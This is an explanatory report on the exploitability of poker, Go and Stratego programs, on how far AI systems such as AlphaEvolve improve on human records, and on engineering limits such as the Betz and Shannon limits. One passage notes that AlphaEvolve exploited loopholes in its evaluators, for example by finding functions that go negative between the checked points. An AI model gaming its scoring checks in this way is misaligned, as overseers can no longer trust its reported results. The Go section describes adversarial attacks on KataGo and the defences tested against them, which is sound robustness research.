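In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues at the University of Alberta published Cepheus, a strategy for limit Texas hold'em, in which bets have fixed sizes. They computed it with a version of counterfactual regret minimization, which took 68.5 days on 4,800 processor cores. They then calculated its exploitability for the whole game and found that a perfect opponent would win just under 0.001 big blinds per hand.

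Someone who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would play about 61 million hands. A perfect opponent would expect to win about 60,000 big blinds from Cepheus in that time. The standard deviation from luck would be about 39,000 big blinds, so even a lifetime of results would not establish with 95% confidence that the opponent was better. Bowling and colleagues called the game "essentially solved" on this basis.

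No-limit hold'em allows bets of any size and has roughly $10^{161}$ decision points, too many for the same calculation. Programs therefore solve a simplified game in which similar hands count as identical and only a few bet sizes are allowed. Viliam Lisý and Bowling (2017), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested how well such solutions perform in the real game. Their method, called local best response, uses the program's strategy to calculate how likely the program is to hold each possible hand. It then chooses the action that would earn the most if neither player bet again.

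This method exploits opponents crudely, so its winnings are only a lower bound on their exploitability. Even so, strong programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition lost more than 3 big blinds per hand to it, four times what they would have lost by folding every hand. They had done well against each other because none of them looked for these weaknesses. A strategy that is very close to equilibrium in the simplified game can be very far from it in the real one.

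Newer programs reduced the problem by recalculating their strategy during each hand. Local best response lost money against one of these, DeepStack. This result is encouraging but doesn't prove DeepStack has low exploitability, since a better method might find a weakness.

Another such program, Libratus, played 120,000 hands against four leading professionals in January 2017 and won by 0.147 big blinds per hand. The probability of doing this well by luck was about 0.0002. The professionals compared notes in the evenings to look for weaknesses, while Libratus added responses to the bet sizes they had used. The four experts could not find a lasting way to beat the program in 20 days, but nobody knows how much a perfect opponent would have won.

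Pluribus, also designed by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, extended these methods to six players, where equilibrium play doesn't guarantee against losing on average. In 10,000 hands against five professionals, it won an average of 0.048 big blinds per hand, with a standard error of 0.025. In another test, five copies of Pluribus, which didn't collude, played against one professional at a time and won an average of 0.032 big blinds per hand. Poker rules forbid players to cooperate, which removes much of the danger in the heads-or-tails example. Outside a card room, opponents may be free to cooperate.

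### Go

KataGo is a freely available Go program that plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it. The second program played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's neural network to predict its moves. Training it took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

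The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the players alternate colours, perfect play averages 0. KataGo's exploitability was therefore at least 0.94 out of a possible 1.

The attack lets KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo evaluates the ring as safe until the ring can no longer be saved. More search helped KataGo, but the attacker still won most games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move.

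Amateurs can easily beat the attacking program, even though it beats KataGo, which beats every professional. These results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so no single ranking of strength can describe them. People can also learn the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play.

Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), training a new attacker against each defended program.

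| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on positions from the known attack | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of attack and retraining | 81% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

Some defences stopped the original attack, but most of the new attacks that worked reliably used variations on the same ring of stones. Each program was far stronger at Go than any human but lacked knowledge that a beginner could learn in minutes.

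The poker and Go tests both show that strong average play doesn't imply low exploitability. However, Lisý and Bowling's method used the poker programs' strategies directly, and the Go attacker trained against a fixed copy of its opponent that it could play as often as needed. An opponent with no copy and only a few attempts might never find the weakness, but once someone has found it, others can use it without repeating the search.

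### Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a board and identifies the opponent's pieces mainly by attacking them. Each side has about $1.4\times10^{33}$ possible arrangements, so a program can't track the probability of every one as it can with poker hands.

DeepMind's DeepNash (2022) learned by playing against itself with a method designed to move towards equilibrium instead of cycling. It won 42 of 50 ranked games against people on the Gravon website, which placed it among the top three players there, but it did not surpass the best humans.

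In November 2025 Samuel Sokota and colleagues introduced Ataraxos, a Stratego program that combines learning from self-play with search during the game. It won 15 of 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player, drew four and lost one. Training cost a few thousand dollars, whereas earlier efforts had cost millions.

These results show that Ataraxos was much stronger than its opponent, but they don't usefully limit how exploitable it might be. KataGo had also beaten everyone before researchers trained a program specifically to attack it. A person has little chance of finding a comparable weakness in twenty games, and the full game is too large for anyone to calculate the best reply to Ataraxos's strategy.

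### Exploiting weak opponents

Equilibrium play limits losses, but it doesn't maximize gains. Against the opponent who plays rock 40% of the time, a player who chooses each option equally often still averages 0. Playing paper more often earns more but risks a larger loss if the opponent notices and switches to scissors.

| Strategy | Gain against 40/30/30 | Largest possible average loss |
|---|---|---|
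| Equal chances | 0 | 0 |
| Always paper in a fifth of rounds, equal chances in the rest | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Always paper | 0.1 | 1 |

In this example, every extra 0.01 of expected gain adds 0.1 to the possible loss. The risk may be worth taking against someone who never adapts. But a clever opponent could deliberately play too much rock for a while and then switch.

Rock-paper-scissors makes equilibrium play look weaker than it usually is, because no option loses to it on average. In poker, many actions lose to it. For example, a player who folds a pair of aces before the other player has bet gives up money against almost any strategy, including an equilibrium one. Libratus could therefore win by a wide margin without modelling individual opponents' habits, although a program that targeted their mistakes might have won more.

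## How far do AI-found solutions improve on the best human ones?

AI systems now beat the world's best programmers in timed optimization contests. On problems that specialists have studied for decades, AI improvements are usually small, often below 1%. A few have mattered much more, including a May 2026 result showing that mathematicians had been wrong about the best way to arrange points in a plane. The size of a gain also depends on whether the AI is compared with a person working by hand, an expert using good software or the best result a whole field has produced.

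### Tours drawn by eye

Psychologists have measured how well people solve travelling salesman problems without a computer. MacGregor and Ormerod (1996), in *Human performance on the traveling salesman problem*, gave volunteers maps of 10 or 20 points and up to five minutes for each. *A model of human performance on the travelling salesperson problem* (MacGregor, Ormerod and Chronicle, 2000) reports that the average tour was 3.8% longer than the optimum with 10 points and 6.3% longer with 20. The best human tour of each map was optimal with 10 points and averaged 1.5% longer than the optimum with 20. Tours that always went to the nearest unvisited point averaged 6.0% and 11.5% longer than the optimum.

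Only 11 of the volunteers' 455 tours contained lines that crossed, and 449 visited the outermost points in their order around the edge. The shortest tour of a flat map never crosses itself and always visits the outermost points in that order, which may be why untrained people do so well.

The gap between people's tours and the shortest possible ones grows with the number of points on the map, then levels off. In *Human Performance on Visually Presented Traveling Salesperson Problems*, Dry, Lee and colleagues gave 40 people maps of 10 to 120 points with no time limit. On maps of more than 70 points, the average gap levelled off at about 11%. People took roughly 1.7 seconds per point, or about three and a half minutes for a 120-point tour. Dry and colleagues estimated the shortest tours with a heuristic, so the true gap may be slightly larger.

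The gap also depends on the map. In *A Model of Fast Human Performance on a Computationally Hard Problem*, Best (2005) found an average gap of 4.1% on random 20-point maps but 8.2% on the 20-point maps from the 1996 experiments. People did not improve significantly on a second round of random maps. But in *People Efficiently Explore the Solution Space*, Acuña and Parada (2010) found that people do improve when they can try repeatedly and get feedback, although they seemed to run out of ideas after many attempts.

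The best tour is harder to find than a good one, especially outdoors. In a game where players walk to between 4 and 27 real places, only 18% found the best order (Sengupta and Fränti, 2021, *Comparison of eleven measures for estimating difficulty of open-loop TSP instances*).

People who plan large tours by eye produce routes that average 11% longer than the shortest possible, so they could save about a tenth of the distance. A company that already uses the best routing software could save almost nothing, since LKH took an hour to find a Korean tour within 0.09% of the shortest.

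### Contests with a deadline

AtCoder, a Japanese company, runs contests in which programmers write heuristics for an unfamiliar optimization problem, usually one whose optimum nobody knows. It ranks the programs by their scores on new inputs. *ALE-Bench* tests AI on 40 problems from past contests. In one of them, the program receives a long list of orders on a grid, each with a pickup and a delivery. It has to choose a given number of orders and find a short route that makes each pickup before its delivery.

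AI systems went from good results to first place in programming contests in a little over a year. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* reports that the Japanese company's agent finished 21st among more than 1,000 people in a contest in May 2025. At the World Tour Finals that summer, an OpenAI model competed against 12 of the best human contestants for ten hours. The model led for most of the day, but the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, overtook it. heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) reports that the two leaders had identical hardware. GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) gives the final scores as 1.812 trillion points for Dębiak and 1.655 trillion for the model, a margin of 9.5%.

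In December 2025 Sakana AI's agent won a four-hour contest against 804 people. Contestants had to plan 500 steps of investment in machines that make apples, machines that build those machines, and so on. The problem's setter had expected it to be difficult for language models. The organizers expected programs to choose an overall plan first and then refine its details. The agent's program could also rebuild large parts of the plan during refinement, so it could escape from plans that no small change would improve. Sakana AI says the attempt cost about $1,300, which covered 4,773 calls to language models and some computing. A single win can give too favourable a picture, however, and the agent's rating over all its contests was equivalent to 66th place.

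The 2026 final was much more one-sided. It lasted two days, and the organizers chose a problem they thought would favour people. OpenAI's system won easily, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). The margin is hard to express in points, but Dębiak guessed people would need at least a few more days to reach the same score.

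The following day, OpenAI also won the algorithm division, where the problems have exact answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that it scored 8,300 against the best human's 4,300. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that an Nvidia system won a similar contest, the 2026 informatics olympiad for school pupils, by 535.4 points to 498.27. These scores measure how many problems a contestant can solve in time, and are little help in judging how close anyone comes to an unknown optimum.

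AI has a smaller lead on an older heuristic contest, where developers could keep working after the deadline. Wizwand's *Heuristic Competitive Programming on AtCoder Heuristic Contest 039* lists these scores:

| Contestant | Score | Compared with the best human |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleTES (AI) | 567,503 | +0.09% |
| TTT-Discover (AI) | 567,057 | +0.01% |
| Best human | 566,997 | |
| ShinkaEvolve (AI) | 558,026 | −1.6% |
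| Second-best human | 557,212 | −1.7% |
| Sakana's agent (AI) | 550,647 | −2.9% |

The human winner beat the human runner-up by more than any AI system has beaten the winner. This could mean that the best solutions are close to the optimum, or that people and AI systems are using the same kind of solution while a better kind exists. Without a proven bound, the scores can't show which.

### How AlphaEvolve works

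AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that produced the hardness gadgets for metric tours, searches for better solutions by rewriting programs. Suppose the task is to link 50 points with as many links as possible while avoiding triangles and loops of four links. An ordinary local search would add and remove links. AlphaEvolve instead changes a program that builds the network:

1. The user describes the problem and supplies a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that gives every solution a score. Here the score could be the number of links, minus a penalty for each forbidden loop.
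2. A language model receives some of the best programs so far and proposes changes to their code.
3. The evaluator runs each new program and scores the network it builds.
4. AlphaEvolve keeps the programs with high scores and returns to the second step, usually thousands of times.

The best network has 175 links and a very regular structure, so a short program can build it. Most of the mediocre networks that trap a local search are irregular and have no short description. Searching among programs therefore favours regular networks.

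For problems whose optimal solutions have no simple pattern, AlphaEvolve evolves programs that search for a solution. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far. One slow call to the language model can therefore produce a program that quickly searches millions of candidates. Programs that make large changes tend to score well early on, but fine adjustments work better later.

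DeepMind's earlier system, FunSearch, used the same loop on programs of only 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of calls to a language model. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) describes FunSearch's results as among the first on open problems to come from language models. One result concerned a card game in which each card has eight features, each with three possible values. FunSearch found 512 cards of which no three form a "set", 16 more than the previous record.

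### AlphaEvolve's results

In DeepMind's 2025 white paper, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution on about 75% of more than 50 mathematical problems and improved on it in about 20%. On a separate group of 54 matrix multiplication problems of different sizes, it matched the record on 38, beat it on 14 and fell short on two.

Most of the improvements were small. Since 1969, the best method for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers had needed 49 multiplications, and AlphaEvolve found one that needs 48. In 11 dimensions, it arranged 593 equal spheres so that all of them touch a central one; the previous record was 592.

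In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and reported AlphaEvolve's failures as well as its successes. It rediscovered the best known solution in most cases, improved on it in several and fell short in others.

One of these problems concerns the sum of two random numbers drawn independently from the same distribution on an interval half a unit long. The sum lies in an interval one unit long. The task is to choose the distribution so that the sum's maximum probability density is as low as possible.

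| Distribution | Highest density of the sum |
|---|---|
| Every number equally likely | 2 |
| A formula that some mathematicians thought optimal | 1.5708 |
| Best human result, from a numerical search | 1.5099 |
| AlphaEvolve | 1.5032 |
| Proven lower limit | 1.28 |

AlphaEvolve lowered the human record by 0.4%. The earlier numerical search had lowered the peak by 3.9% once people stopped relying on the formula. In one test on this problem, beating the published record took only a few dollars' worth of calls to a cheap language model.

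In another case, AlphaEvolve found a formula that works for infinitely many sizes of a problem. A finite version of three-dimensional space has $p^3$ points, where $p$ is a prime number, and a Kakeya set contains a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve's sets have

$$\frac{p^3}{4}+\frac{7p^2}{8}-\frac18$$

points whenever $p$ is one more than a multiple of four. For $p=101$ that is 266,501 points, and a proven bound shows that no Kakeya set can have fewer than 260,145. Earlier constructions had the same first two terms, so AlphaEvolve saved at most some small multiple of $p$. A second AI system, Deep Think, proved the formula, and a third, AlphaProof, turned the proof into a computer-checked one.

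### What people contribute

A hint from an expert can greatly improve the result. In a Nikodym set, every point of the space lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The aim is to leave out as many points as possible. In a plane with $q^2$ points, AlphaEvolve at first left out only about $q \log q$. Georgiev and colleagues then told it that leaving out about $q^{3/2}$ was possible, without explaining how, and it eventually did so. For $q = 10{,}201$, ignoring constant factors, this means leaving out about a million points instead of 94,000.

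People who knew the subject always got much better results from AlphaEvolve than people who did not. Someone also has to write an evaluator without loopholes. For example, if the evaluator checks that a function is positive only at certain points, AlphaEvolve may find a function that is negative between them. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit such loopholes in several ways.

Setting up a problem took them a few hours on average, but it can take far longer in other fields. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months adjusting their goals and scoring rules before AlphaEvolve produced valid solutions.

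*CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems. Timo Berthold and colleagues wrote some of AlphaEvolve's geometric problems as ordinary optimization problems and gave them to two standard solvers, which reproduced the AI results and in several cases improved on them. Part of AlphaEvolve's gain on these problems may therefore have come from choosing problems that nobody had tried to solve with a modern solver.

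### Unit distances

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give $n-1$ pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about $2n$, because most points have four neighbours and each pair is shared by two points.

Finer grids do better. If the spacing is 1/5, a point has neighbours one unit away at 5 steps along a row or column, and also at 3 steps one way and 4 steps the other, because $3^2+4^2=5^2$. That makes 12 neighbours and about $6n$ pairs in a large grid. By choosing spacings with more and more such coincidences, Erdős reached

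$$n^{1+C/\log\log n}$$

pairs, where $C$ is a constant. The exponent approaches 1 as $n$ grows, and Erdős conjectured that this is true of every arrangement. Most mathematicians came to believe that grids were essentially the best possible.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of $n$, some arrangement of $n$ points has at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs at distance 1, for some fixed $\delta > 0$. Grids correspond to the Gaussian integers, the numbers $a+bi$ where $a$ and $b$ are integers. The model replaced these with larger number systems whose extra symmetries produce many more differences of length 1. Specialists in algebraic number theory knew the tools well, but nobody had expected them to help with this problem.

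The model was general-purpose, and OpenAI had not built it to search for arrangements of points. An AlphaEvolve-style search would probably have missed the construction. The original proof gave no value for $\delta$, but Will Sawin of Princeton showed it can be 0.014. If $C$ were 1, the exponent in Erdős's formula would stay above 1.014 until $n$ had more than $10^{30}$ digits. An evaluator that counted pairs among a few thousand points would therefore have been unlikely to favour the new arrangements.

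The discovery has no obvious practical value at ordinary sizes, but it changed what mathematicians thought possible. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that people improved the result substantially within weeks. Four mathematicians also used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products. Much more improvement may be possible, since the best known upper bound, from 1984, is proportional to $n^{4/3}$.

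### Chips, antennas and proteins

A physical design has to work when somebody builds it, so a good score in a simulation is not enough.

In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that their system, now called AlphaChip, took under six hours to produce chip layouts as good as or better than those of human engineers, who could take months. The system decides where to put a chip's large components, mostly blocks of memory. It places them one at a time and learns from a score based on the length of the wires and how crowded they are.

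Critics doubted that Google's chip-design system was better than existing software. In 2023 Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tested a version of the method on public designs and found that simulated annealing, a heuristic from the 1980s, generally gave better results. Google's team replied that these tests left out the system's training on earlier chips, used far less computing power and stopped before the system finished learning. *Nature* investigated the original paper and let it stand, with an addendum.

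Google has since used AlphaChip in several generations of its AI chips. The company reports that in three successive generations, the wires in the blocks AlphaChip laid out were 3.2%, 4.5% and 6.2% shorter than in its engineers' layouts. This is good evidence that the method is useful to Google. But the designs are secret, so outsiders can't check whether the best conventional software would have done as well.

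*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists circuit design among AlphaEvolve's uses. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for one of Google's chips, and the chip's designers confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly.

A much older example produced a far larger gain. In 2006 NASA launched three small satellites with antennas that an evolutionary algorithm had designed, without any language model. The program described each antenna as a list of instructions for bending and branching a wire, simulated its performance, and kept and varied the best designs. On a model of the satellite, a pair of conventional antennas from a contractor had an efficiency of 38%, while two evolved antennas reached 93%. The evolved design also took about three person-months of work instead of five. However, there was no long-standing record to beat, because the contractor's antenna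 was one team's solution to a new set of requirements.

In 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProteo designed proteins that attach to a chosen target, a common first step towards a drug or a diagnostic test. Nobody designs such proteins by hand, so its results measure progress in software more than an advantage over human designers. In laboratory tests on seven targets, between 9% and 88% of the designs attached, depending on the target. The best ones held on 3 to 300 times as tightly as the best earlier designs. The system failed on an eighth target, a protein involved in inflammation.

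### Gains compared with headroom

The next table shows how much of the possible improvement each new solution achieved. The last column is the gain divided by the distance from the previous best to the proven limit.

| Problem | Previous best | New result | Proven limit | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tour of 100 stops, drawn by eye | 11% too long | Optimal, with an ordinary solver | Optimal | 100% |
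| Efficiency of the satellite antennas | 38% | 93% | 100% | 89% |
| Multiplications for 4-by-4 complex matrices | 49 | 48 | 34 | 7% |
| Exponent for unit distances | 1 | 1.014 | 1.333 | 4% |
| Highest density of the sum | 1.5099 | 1.5032 | 1.28 | 3% |
| Spheres touching a central one, 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 | 868 | 0.4% |

The shares are large where people had made little effort and small where specialists had competed for years. But the small shares are only minimums, because the true optimum may be well short of the proven limit. For example, if no method can multiply the matrices with fewer than 48 multiplications, AlphaEvolve has achieved all of the possible improvement. The table omits the contests because nobody has published useful limits for their problems.

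### Which results become known

Companies announce successes much more often than failures, so it helps to know how many problems a system tried. Quanta Magazine gives two such figures for Google DeepMind's work on open Erdős problems in 2026. In January one team reported solving four of the 700 problems it tried (0.6%) and finding forgotten solutions to nine more. In May another team reported solving nine of 353 (2.5%), at a few hundred dollars per problem. OpenAI's October release covered 9% of the problems its model had tried. The three groups of problems differ, so the rise can't be entirely due to better models.

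An ordinary AI result can look like a breakthrough if the human record it is compared with is weak. On Christmas Day 2025, two young enthusiasts announced that a language model had solved Erdős Problem 333. Within hours, someone else pointed out that Erdős had dealt with it in a 1977 paper. Contest results can also be a weak comparison, because the best programmer in a four-hour contest might do much better with a month.

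In nearly all the examples, a computer can also check solutions quickly and reliably. It can measure a tour, count multiplications or run a contest program thousands of times a day. A plan for a new company or a military campaign can't be checked this way, and a simulation would have errors that a powerful search could exploit. AlphaEvolve's record is therefore weak evidence about how well AI can make such plans.

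Published results can also understate what AI can do. The language models behind AlphaEvolve's 2025 results are much weaker than those of late 2026, so attempts that failed in 2025 may succeed now. For example, AlphaEvolve did not improve the best known exponent for multiplying large matrices, but OpenAI's model did a year later.

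## Where are human designs already close to a theoretical limit?

Large electric motors are within 1% of a physical limit, and the best silicon solar cells are within 5% of theirs. Such limits follow from the laws of physics, so they apply to an AI as much as to a human engineer. Computer chips and ordinary software could improve far more, sometimes by a factor of thousands. Many limits apply to only one kind of device, and engineers have passed some of them by building another kind.

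### The Betz limit

A wind turbine can't take all the energy out of the wind, because air that stopped behind the rotor would block the air coming after it. In 1920 the German physicist Albert Betz calculated the most it could take. He modeled the rotor as a thin, frictionless disc of area $A$. Air of density $\rho$ approaches at speed $V$ and has slowed by a fraction $a$ when it reaches the disc.

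1. Air crosses the disc at speed $V(1-a)$, so the mass passing through each second is $\rho A V(1-a)$.
2. Far behind the disc, the air has slowed by twice as much, to $V(1-2a)$. Broberg, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Getting More Out of the Wind*, show this by calculating the power in two ways. If the air ends up at speed $w$, each kilogram loses energy $(V^2-w^2)/2$. But power is also force times speed, and the force is the momentum lost each second, so each kilogram gives up $(V-w)$ times the speed at the disc. The two agree only if the speed at the disc is halfway between $V$ and $w$.
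3. Each kilogram therefore gives up $2a(1-a)V^2$, and the total power is $2\rho A V^3 a(1-a)^2$.
4. Without the disc, wind crossing the same area would carry a power of $\tfrac12\rho A V^3$. Dividing by this gives the captured share,

$$C = 4a(1-a)^2.$$

The slope of this curve is $4(1-a)(1-3a)$, which is zero at $a=1/3$, where the share is $4\times\frac13\times\frac49=\frac{16}{27}$, or 59.3%. Here, a third of the oncoming air flows around the disc. The other two thirds pass through and leave at a third of their original speed, having lost eight ninths of their energy. Two thirds of eight ninths is again 16/27.

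The calculation doesn't depend on the number or shape of the blades, so no choice of blades can beat the result. The peak is also fairly flat. Any value of $a$ from 0.25 to 0.42 captures more than 56%, so a designer can miss the best value by a wide margin and lose little.

Real rotors fall short of the Betz limit because they also lose power to drag, to swirling air and at the blade tips. *Definition of the IEA Wind 15-Megawatt Offshore Reference Wind Turbine* (Gaertner, Rinker and colleagues, 2020) describes a public design meant to represent what the industry can build. Its rotor captures 48.9% of the wind's power, or 82.5% of the Betz limit. A rotor of the same size operating at the limit would capture 21% more.

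### Remaining gains

The next table compares several technologies with their limits. The last column shows the most that output could still rise with the same input or, for codes, the most that signal power could fall.

| Technology | Limit | Best figure | Remaining gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large electric motors | 100% | 99.13% | 0.9% |
| Error-correcting codes, very long blocks | Shannon capacity | 0.04 decibels away | 0.9% |
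| Silicon solar cells | 29.4% | 28.13% | 4.5% |
| Wind turbine rotors | 59.3% | 48.9% | 21% |
| Gas power plants | About 85% | 64.18% | 32% |

The wind figure is for the reference design and the others are records. The engineering company ABB built the motor for an Indian steel plant. According to Control Global's *ABB motor sets new world record by achieving 99.13% energy efficiency* (2025), the previous record was 99.05%, set in 2017. Eight years of work therefore raised the useful output by less than 0.1% but cut the wasted energy by about 8%, which matters more for cooling the motor.

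The Chinese manufacturer LONGi (2026) reported the silicon record in April, three months after reaching 28.04%. Armin Richter and colleagues calculated the 29.4% limit in 2013 for an ideal silicon cell in ordinary sunlight.

The most efficient gas plants are combined-cycle plants, which burn gas in one turbine and use its exhaust heat to make steam for another. If the first turbine converts 43% of the fuel's energy and the steam turbine converts 37% of what is left, the plant reaches 64%. Keadby 2 in England holds the record of 64.18%, according to Guinness World Records' *Most efficient combined cycle power plant*.

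The limit for such plants comes from Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines. An engine that takes in heat at temperature $T_h$ and releases it at $T_c$ can convert at most $1-T_c/T_h$ of the heat into work, with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. For gas at 1,600 °C and surroundings at 15 °C, that is $1-288/1873$, or about 85%. But the gas cools as it gives up heat, and cooler gas can do less work. The true limit is therefore lower, and the table overstates how much these plants could still improve.

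### Error-correcting codes

Suppose a radio link randomly flips 11% of the bits it carries. If the sender repeats every bit 25 times and the receiver takes a majority vote, fewer than one bit in a million will be wrong, but this uses most of the link's capacity on repeats. In 1948 Claude Shannon proved that just over two transmitted bits per message bit are enough to make errors as rare as desired if the sender encodes long blocks together, while reliable communication is impossible with fewer than two.

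The second half of this result follows from counting, much like the limit on sorting parcels:

1. In a long block of $n$ bits, about 11% flip. There are roughly $2^{n/2}$ ways this can happen.
2. Each message can therefore arrive as any of about $2^{n/2}$ different blocks.
3. Only $2^n$ blocks exist. If no two messages are to arrive as the same block, there is room for only about $2^n/2^{n/2}=2^{n/2}$ messages, or $n/2$ message bits.

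The capacity of this link is therefore half a message bit per transmitted bit. Shannon showed that randomly chosen codes come close to capacity, but a receiver would have to compare each block with every possible message. For blocks of 1,000 bits, that could mean $2^{500}$ comparisons. Finding the most likely message is NP-hard for arbitrary linear codes. Engineers avoid this problem by choosing codes that are easy to decode.

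Low-density parity-check codes, which Robert Gallager introduced in the early 1960s, are of this type. Each check requires a small group of bits to contain an even number of ones. Suppose one check covers bits $x$, $y$ and $z$. The receiver is 90% sure that $x$ is 0, 90% sure that $y$ is 1, and only 60% sure that $z$ is 1. The check requires $z$ to be 1 if $x$ and $y$ differ, which they do with probability $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82$. Combining this with the receiver's own reading of $z$ raises the probability that $z$ is 1 from 60% to 87%. The receiver also uses the other checks on $z$ to update this probability, and uses what it learns about $z$ to update the other bits in those checks. If the noise is low enough, nearly every bit is certain after many rounds.

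*The Capacity of Low-Density Parity-Check Codes Under Message-Passing Decoding* (Richardson and Urbanke, 2001) showed how to calculate the noise level at which message-passing decoding stops working for a given family of very long codes. Designers could then search for better families without simulating each one. *Design of Capacity-Approaching Irregular Low-Density Parity-Check Codes* (Richardson, Shokrollahi and Urbanke, 2001) found that highly irregular codes work best. In these codes, bits that belong to many checks become certain early and then help to settle the bits that belong to only a few.

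Also in 2001, *On the design of low-density parity-check codes*, by Chung, Forney and colleagues, reported a code with a calculated threshold within 0.0045 decibels of the Shannon limit. Their channel adds random noise to each signal instead of flipping bits, and the gap measures the extra signal power the code needs. No other code for that channel could use more than about 0.1% less power than this one.

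That threshold assumes unlimited block length. In a simulation with blocks of 10 million bits, a somewhat simpler code came within 0.04 decibels, or 0.9%, of the theoretical limit while getting one bit in a million wrong. At a million bits a second, each block takes ten seconds to arrive, which is too long a delay for a phone call.

Shorter blocks have a stricter limit because the fraction of flipped bits varies more from block to block. In 2010, Yury Polyanskiy, Vincent Poor and Sergio Verdú published a formula that gives a limit of about 0.41 message bits per transmitted bit for 1,000-bit blocks on the 11% link, if one block in 1,000 may fail. A short code that looks far from Shannon's limit may therefore be close to the best possible for its length.

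### Where much more room remains

Computers are still far from the physical limit on energy use. In 1961 Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit must release at least $kT\ln 2$ of heat, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the temperature. At room temperature this is $2.9\times10^{-21}$ joules. Nvidia's H100 chip, introduced in 2022, uses about $7\times10^{-13}$ joules for each 16-bit operation at full speed. If each operation erases 1,000 bits, the chip uses about 240,000 times this minimum energy.

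Ordinary transistors can't close most of that gap. According to slides from the National Research Council (2011), a transistor's switch-on voltage has to be at least 0.2 to 0.3 volts, because transistors with lower thresholds leak too much current. The supply voltage has to be at least three times as high. Switching energy grows with the square of the supply voltage, so a new kind of switch that worked at a tenth of the voltage would use about a hundredth of the energy. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle avoid erasing bits, so Landauer's bound isn't a minimum for every possible computer.

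Software can also waste most of a machine's power. In *There's plenty of room at the Top*, Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) multiplied two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices on one 18-core computer, starting with a simple Python program.

| Program | Time | Speedup over the first |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Python | 7 hours | 1 |
| The same method in C | 9 minutes | 47 |
| Running on all cores | 70 seconds | 366 |
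| Reorganized to use fast memory well | 3.8 seconds | 6,727 |
| Using the processor's vector instructions | 0.41 seconds | 62,806 |

The last version ran at about 40% of the processor's peak speed, so further tuning with the same number of operations could make it at most 2.5 times faster.

This example is extreme. PyPy's *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018), a blog post on a similar comparison, says that Python is completely unsuited to the problem and that exaggerated results are to be expected. Programmers who multiply large matrices in Python normally call a library that experts have already tuned, so they have little left to gain. Most other code has not been tuned this way, but probably few programs could be made 60,000 times faster.

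An enzyme, a protein that speeds up reactions in cells, can't process molecules faster than they drift into it. This limits a standard measure of its efficiency to about $10^8$ to $10^9$. In 2011 Arren Bar-Even and colleagues found that a typical natural enzyme scores about $10^5$, at least a thousand times lower. A few enzymes reach the limit. Many others may be slower because a faster enzyme doesn't help a cell if another step is the bottleneck, and some reactions may be too difficult for any protein to perform that quickly.

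### Changing the kind of device

The main objection to the table of remaining gains is that a limit may apply to only one class of designs, as the best solar cells in 2026 illustrate. An ordinary cell contains one light-absorbing material, which can't use photons below a certain energy, its band gap. From each photon above the gap, it keeps at most the gap energy and loses the rest as heat. A material with a small gap therefore uses more of the light but gets less energy from each photon. William Shockley and Hans Queisser worked out the best compromise in 1961, and for ordinary sunlight the resulting limit on efficiency is 33.7%. Silicon's limit is lower because its band gap isn't ideal and some energy is lost in other ways.

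A tandem cell puts a second material with a larger band gap on top of the silicon. The top layer gets more energy out of blue light and lets red light through to the silicon. A LONGi tandem reached 33.9% efficiency in November 2023, which AAP called the first result above the single-material limit. The record was 35.5% in July 2026, and LONGi gives the theoretical limit for this type of tandem as 43%. Designers can raise the efficiency of the best silicon cell by at most 4.5% using silicon alone, but by up to 53% if they can add a second layer.

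Adding more layers to a solar cell raises its efficiency limit again, to about 68% for an infinite stack in unconcentrated sunlight. Thermodynamics limits every device that runs on sunlight to about 93% efficiency.

The Betz limit likewise depends on assumptions about the turbine and the wind. The table shows what happens when theorists drop these assumptions one at a time.

| Assumption dropped | Largest share captured | Evidence |
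|---|---|---|
| Pressure far behind the rotor returns to normal | 59.8% | Model that agrees well with simulations |
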